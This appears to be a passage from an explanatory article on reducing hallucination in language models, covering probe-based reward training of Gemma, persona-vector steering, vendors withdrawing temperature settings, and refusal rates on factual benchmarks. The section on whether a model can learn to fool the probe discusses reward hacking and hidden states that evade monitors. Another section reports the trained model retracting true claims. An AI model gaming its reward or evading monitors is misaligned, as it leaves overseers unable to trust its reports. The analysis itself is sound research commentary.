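The system withdraws more claims than it repairs. Of the 9.6 errors that remained on average in an answer with inserted corrections, the alarm caught about 5.4. Gemma replaced 1.2 of these with a true statement, retracted 1.9 and mishandled the rest. Some of the errors counted as fixed are closer to retractions. In one answer, Gemma cited a nonexistent 2010 study on cancer cells. Gemini counted the correction as a fix, though it said that no such study existed and that the point was generally understood from numerous others.

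Training also made Gemma too likely to correct or retract true claims. The alarm flagged a true claim about once per answer. With a single response, untrained Gemma kept 29 to 44 percent of these claims, but the trained model kept almost none. The reward rules probably explain the change, because they give points for good corrections and retractions. Nearly nine in ten alarms were justified, so a model could score well by treating every alarm as correct.

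An unjustified retraction can spoil the rest of an answer. When a user asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, Gemma wrote partway through its answer that it knew of no such case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. About 3 percent of answers broke down this way.

### General ability, cost and the AI grader

Training did little visible damage to Gemma's other abilities. Its score changed by at most one percentage point on nine of ten standard benchmarks, and fell from 69.2 to 67.2 percent on the tenth, the MMLU exam. But some of these tests may not have been sensitive enough to detect damage. The untrained model scored only 23 percent on a mathematics benchmark for which Google reports 84 percent. The researchers suspect that differences in prompting, answer extraction and scoring explain the gap. Gemini also compared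 whole answers from the two models and preferred the trained one in 508 of 999 cases, about as often as chance.

Prasad and colleagues estimate that the probes are about 90 times cheaper per rewarded response than Gemini. They base this on the first 300 training steps, which needed almost ten million rewards. Gemini would have cost $344,064, at $35 per thousand web searches, while the probes cost $3,818 in computing time.

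This calculation leaves out the cost of training the probes. Gemini used web search to grade about 659,000 corrections and retractions, which provided the labels for the two reward probes. At the same price, this grading would have cost about $23,000. Including it reduces the cost advantage for a single training run to about 13 times. The labels can be reused, so the advantage would grow with further runs.

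A more serious weakness is that Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and measured the final result. If Gemini tends to mark true but obscure claims as unsupported, the probes will learn the same bias, Gemma will learn to avoid or retract those claims, and the evaluation will count this as an improvement. The researchers checked over 500 labels by hand but don't report an error rate. For comparison, Claude wrongly flagged 16 percent of unaltered details in the check by Obeso and colleagues.

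Goodfire has published full answers with Gemini's verdicts, so outsiders can check some of them. A stronger test would be for another group to repeat the training and have people verify the claims.

### Can a model learn to fool the probe?

Rewarding a model based on a probe of its own hidden states carries a well-known risk. The model can increase its reward by making fewer false claims, or by changing its hidden states so that the probe no longer detects false claims. In the second case, the model would still make the errors, and its developers could no longer rely on the probe to find them. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge this concern and cite 2024 work by Bailey and colleagues on hidden states that evade such monitors.

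The reward depends on the hidden states of a frozen copy of the model, and these depend only on the text the copy reads. The trained model therefore can't raise its reward by changing its own hidden states unless it also changes the text it writes.

But freezing the copy doesn't prevent the model from learning to write false corrections that the probe rates highly. The probe gave one failed correction shown in the paper a score of 0.785 out of 1. The requirement that responses be readable and specific rules out gibberish, but a false correction can meet it.

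The results give some evidence against large-scale reward hacking. The share of detected errors that Gemma fixed or retracted rose from 17 to 52 percent, as graded by Gemini, which did not supply the rewards during training. If Gemma had learned only to score well on the probes, this share should not have risen so much. Still, the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, so both may wrongly accept the same false corrections.

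The alarm also worked almost as well after training. It detected 62 percent of the unsupported claims by untrained Gemma and 61 percent of those by the trained model, even though in the second case it ran on the trained model's hidden states. This is reassuring, but training never rewarded Gemma for avoiding the alarm.

The researchers also used the reward probes to choose among 32 responses, with hidden states from either the frozen copy or the trained model. The success rate was almost the same with both. This test could have detected only a large loss of accuracy, because choosing among 32 responses raised the trained model's success rate only from 52 to 55 percent.

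Goodfire's own account, *Features as Rewards*, concludes that changing behaviour is "far easier than changing representations". The experiment doesn't test this, since it offered no reward for changing representations. The paper is more cautious and accepts that further training might teach the model to evade detection. A direct test would train one model with rewards from a frozen copy and another with rewards from its own hidden states, then compare how many false claims each makes and how many of those the detector misses.

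### Adding a hallucination direction during training

A feature can also be used in training without supplying a reward. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced a method for this in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, and they found vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they prompted a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and took the difference between its average activations in the two cases, as is done for many steering vectors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. The prompts in *Steering at the Source* (2026) tell the model either that it is "a Hallucination assistant" or that it is "a helpful assistant". A vector found this way may reflect a willingness to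 make things up on request, which is different from failing to notice that a fact is missing.

A developer can subtract v while a trained model writes, as in other forms of steering. Preventative steering instead adds v during training and removes it afterwards. Suppose a developer has to train a model on data that contains invented facts. Training would normally push the weights towards invention, because this makes the data easier to predict. If v already pushes the model towards invention, training needs to change the weights less, and removing v afterwards removes that push.

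Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) write in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that Runjin Chen and Arditi recommend preventative steering because it preserves MMLU scores. The choice of layers may also matter, since *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) cites a finding that small edits at every layer preserved MMLU scores better than edits at single layers.

Tang and colleagues tested preventative steering independently. They trained three models on data full of hallucinations and tried strengths from 0 to 3. General ability held up well, with MMLU scores varying by no more than 2.1 points across the strengths. But the method prevented little hallucination. Without steering, all three models had hallucination scores above 96 percent after training. The table gives their scores at the strongest setting, along with the share of harmful requests on a standard test, HarmBench, that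 succeeded without steering and at the strongest setting:

| Model | Hallucination score, strongest steering | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | 72% → 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 61% → 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 91% → 6% |

The "hallucination" vector affected refusals of harmful requests far more than it affected hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that training on invented facts had weakened these refusals and that steering largely restored them. The result fits Gao and colleagues' view that inventing answers and complying with harmful requests are both forms of over-compliance. It also shows that a vector can leave MMLU scores intact while greatly changing other behaviour.

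Subtracting the vector while the model writes looked more effective, with hallucination scores below 6 percent in all three models, but Llama's coherence score fell to 40 percent at the strongest setting. Tang and colleagues applied this method only to the original models, which started with much lower trait scores, and did not measure its effect on MMLU, so their study doesn't show which method does less harm to general ability. Each figure comes from a single run, and the hallucination score measures how strongly the answers show the trait, not how many ordinary questions the model gets wrong.

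## What deployed models show

Tang and colleagues could add and subtract vectors because they worked with open models, whose weights anyone can download. Most people use commercial models through an app or an API, which lets programs send requests to a model. The developer decides which settings users can change, and on several current models they can no longer change the temperature.

### Who can still set the temperature

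Mistral AI's guide *Temperature* gives the traditional advice to use very low values for work that needs accuracy, such as mathematics, classification, healthcare and reasoning, and higher values for brainstorming or fiction. For a mathematics chat assistant, it suggests staying slightly above zero so that the answers don't become too repetitive.

The guide treats the most probable answer as the most accurate one, but its only demonstration can't test this because it uses a question with no right answer. Mistral 7B, a small model, has to name the best mythical creature. At temperature zero it always answers "Dragon", while at 0.2 it sometimes begins a different word, probably "Unicorn". This shows only that a low temperature reduces variety.

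Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, by contrast, strongly recommends keeping the temperature at its default of 1.0, because Google has optimised the models' reasoning for that value. Lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning, two of the fields where Mistral AI recommends them.

For newer models, Google has withdrawn the choice altogether, along with top-p and top-k. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) announce a similar change, and Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* extends Google's to a later model:

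| Model | Effect of setting a temperature other than the default |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 models | Works, but Google advises against it |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Apparently still works |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 | Error |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Can cause an error |

Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the temperature setting without returning an error. Someone who moves an old program to it and leaves the temperature at zero may therefore still believe that the program uses greedy decoding. Google plans for future generations to return an error.

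In its announcements, Anthropic gives no reason for the change. One possible reason, unrelated to truth, is watermarking. According to one entry, text from Sonnet 4.6 might not carry Anthropic's watermark if the request changes the temperature, top-p or top-k. Some watermarks work by influencing the random choice between tokens in a way that software can later recognise, and greedy decoding leaves no random choice to influence. Anthropic doesn't link the watermark to the withdrawal of the setting, so this explanation is only a guess.

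### Low temperature and loops

Google's guide gives no measurements to support its warning, but it is easy to see how a low temperature could cause loops. Suppose that a model has just checked a step in its reasoning. It gives a probability of 0.6 to checking the step again and 0.4 to moving on, and these probabilities stay the same after every check:

| Temperature | Chance of another check | Chance of ten more in a row |
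|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 29% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

This model never moves on to new content with greedy decoding. Lee and colleagues found a related problem in a much older model, which repeated itself far more often with greedy decoding than with top-p sampling.

Google's warning about loops is a good reason to leave the temperature of Gemini 3 alone, but it isn't evidence that a lower temperature would make the model hallucinate more, because a model that never finishes its reasoning gives no false answer. In the HalluHard tests, GLM-4.7 in its reasoning mode had almost the same average hallucination rate at temperature 0 as at 1.

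Even with a fixed temperature, a user can ask the same question several times and compare the answers, so voting and semantic entropy remain possible. But without access to the weights, researchers can't repeat the experiments of Renze and Guven or Fan and colleagues on a model that ignores or rejects a temperature setting.

### The settings that remain

Google advises developers who want more consistent output to write explicit rules into the system instruction, the standing text a model receives before the user's question. Google Cloud suggests two other settings, the level of thinking and a response schema, which fixes the format of the answer. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users can't turn off that model's thinking, but an effort setting controls its depth.

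A schema makes the format of an answer predictable but doesn't make the content true, and it can make declining to answer awkward. An example in Google's guide asks for the details of a football match and requires a winner, a final score and a list of scorers. The schema has no separate field for missing information, so a model that lacks the winner's name can indicate this only in the winner field. The example also gives the model a search tool, which should make the problem less common.

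More thinking could reduce or increase hallucination. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning at length greatly reduced failures of recall in frontier models. But Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which thinking increased hallucination or made models worse at declining to answer. They suggest that training rewards a model for completing its line of reasoning, even when that means justifying a wrong answer. Thinking might help a model recall facts it has stored while also making it more willing to guess at facts it lacks.

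Both companies have also withdrawn prefilling from newer models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Fable 5. Prefilling let developers write the first words of the model's answer. In Kazei's tests on Qwen, prefilling the start of a refusal worked as well as steering. Developers who want more refusals from the newer models have to request them in the instructions instead.

Customers can't steer features with the remaining settings, because none of them edits hidden states. A developer could steer its own model without telling anyone, and outsiders would struggle to detect this, because a model steered to decline can give the same answers as one trained to decline. Useful evidence would have to come from the developer, ideally as separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and refusals with steering on and off.

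### Two OpenAI models on the same test

The choice of model may matter more if customers can no longer set temperature to zero on many models. In OpenAI's comparison on SimpleQA, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini answered similar shares of questions correctly (24 and 22 percent), but o4-mini declined to answer only 1 percent, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent.

A difference in temperature is very unlikely to explain this gap. Suppose o4-mini declined 1 percent of the questions when sampled at temperature 1. To raise this to 52 percent, greedy decoding would have to make the model decline questions that it declined less than 2 percent of the time, on average, when sampled. The birthday example shows that this can happen when hundreds of answers are equally likely, but it is hard to believe for half of a general test. When Fan and colleagues varied the temperature, the largest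 change in any subject was 4.8 percentage points.

The newer model declined selectively. Per 100 questions, it declined 52, answered 22 correctly and answered 26 incorrectly. If o4-mini had declined the same share at random, it would have answered about 12 correctly and 36 incorrectly.

The newer model's refusals look almost too well chosen. If both models had learned the same facts, the newer one would have avoided 49 of the older one's 75 wrong answers while losing only 2 of its 24 right ones. If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, separating them this well would take an AUROC of about 0.9, which is higher than most published values. A likely explanation is that the newer model knew more of the answers than its score suggests and declined to give some of them.

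Yona and colleagues argue that most progress on factual questions has come from models storing more facts, and little from models getting better at recognising what they don't know. They plot results from *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a benchmark by Haas and colleagues, with accuracy over all questions on one axis and accuracy over the questions answered on the other. A model that never declines to answer has the same accuracy on both, so it falls on the diagonal. Most of the frontier models are close to the diagonal, which means they rarely decline. Models that frequently decline make fewer errors but also give fewer right answers. No model comes close to high accuracy on both measures.

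OpenAI's two models are a partial exception to this argument. Accuracy over the questions answered rose from 24 to 46 percent, while accuracy over all questions fell by only two points. The improvement therefore came mainly from declining to answer more often, rather than from stating more facts correctly. But a model that is wrong more than half the time when it answers is still far from the ideal, and one pair of models can't refute a claim about most of the progress in the field.

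### First in accuracy, fifteenth in declining

A more recent result shows the opposite pattern, with a model that has high accuracy but seldom declines to answer. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 performed on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall run by the company Artificial Analysis. The model ranked first in accuracy and first on the overall index, which balances recall against invented facts. It ranked only 15th on the "non-hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model declines among those it doesn't answer correctly. The same rate calculated from the SimpleQA figures would be about 1 percent for o4-mini and about 67 percent for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

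A low rank on this measure doesn't necessarily mean more false answers, as two imaginary models show:

| Per 100 questions | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong | 30 | 35 |
| Declined | 10 | 35 |
| Right minus wrong | 30 | −5 |
| Non-hallucination rate | 25% | 50% |

Model Q has the better non-hallucination rate because it declines half of the questions it can't answer correctly, while P declines only a quarter of the ones it can't. But Q gives more wrong answers overall because there are many more questions it can't answer correctly. Fable 5 may similarly give fewer wrong answers than some models ranked above it. Its rank shows that it is relatively likely to answer when it should decline, which fits the claim that models have gained knowledge faster than they have learned to recognize what they don't know.

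A rank also doesn't show the size of the differences, so the model in 15th place could be one percentage point behind the leader or fifty. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of the model, Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the result may not apply to what its customers use today.

### Answers from memory and answers from the web

AA-Omniscience tests recall, and a model that can search the web may do much better on the same questions. Access to search may depend on the customer's account. Anthropic lets an organisation's administrators block the tool that opens web pages or restrict it to certain sites, and they can control web search similarly. Two companies using the same model could therefore see very different error rates.

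Searching also requires a model to judge what it knows. Yona and colleagues point out that it has to decide when to search and, if the results conflict with its memory, which to trust. Suppose a model answers 100 questions from memory and gets 40 wrong, 15 of them with high confidence. If it searches only when it is unsure, and searching corrects 80 percent of the errors it is used on, the model corrects 20 of the other 25 errors but none of the 15 confident ones, so 20 wrong answers remain. Searching on every question would leave only 8, if no search result replaced a right answer with a wrong one. According to studies Yona and colleagues cite, current search agents tend to search more often than necessary, which costs time and money.

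A model with web search can find the right page and misreport it, which is an intrinsic hallucination. To detect this, graders have to compare the answer with the page as well as with the correct fact, as the HalluHard judge does with cited sources.

### Why these comparisons don't identify a cause

The SimpleQA figures fit the argument that grading without credit for "I don't know" rewards guessing, but they don't show that different grading caused the improvement. Two commercial models usually differ in their training data, their size and several stages of later training. To test the grading explanation, a developer would have to train two copies of one model that differ only in how training scores "I don't know" answers.

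Yona and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joglekar and colleagues in which training taught models to confess to intentional safety violations but did not make them similarly able to confess to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues conclude that a model can't report errors it doesn't represent internally. The probe results of Obeso and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the information is present in the hidden states but doesn't appear in the answer.

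Even a comparison of two versions of one commercial model can be misleading. Claude Opus 5 runs at high effort by default and Opus 5.5 at medium, so a test that uses the defaults compares two effort levels as well as two models. Setting both to the same level doesn't fully solve this, because Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 tends to think more than Opus 5 at the same setting.

Safety filters can distort the count of refusals too. Opus 5.5 runs with separate classifiers that can block requests about biology or cybersecurity. If one of them blocks a harmless factual question, a grader might mistakenly record the block as an "I don't know" from the model. If the customer has turned on a fallback option, a different model answers the blocked question, and its answer could count towards Opus 5.5's score. Anthropic labels blocked requests in the data it returns, so testers can separate them from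 the model's own "I don't know" answers.
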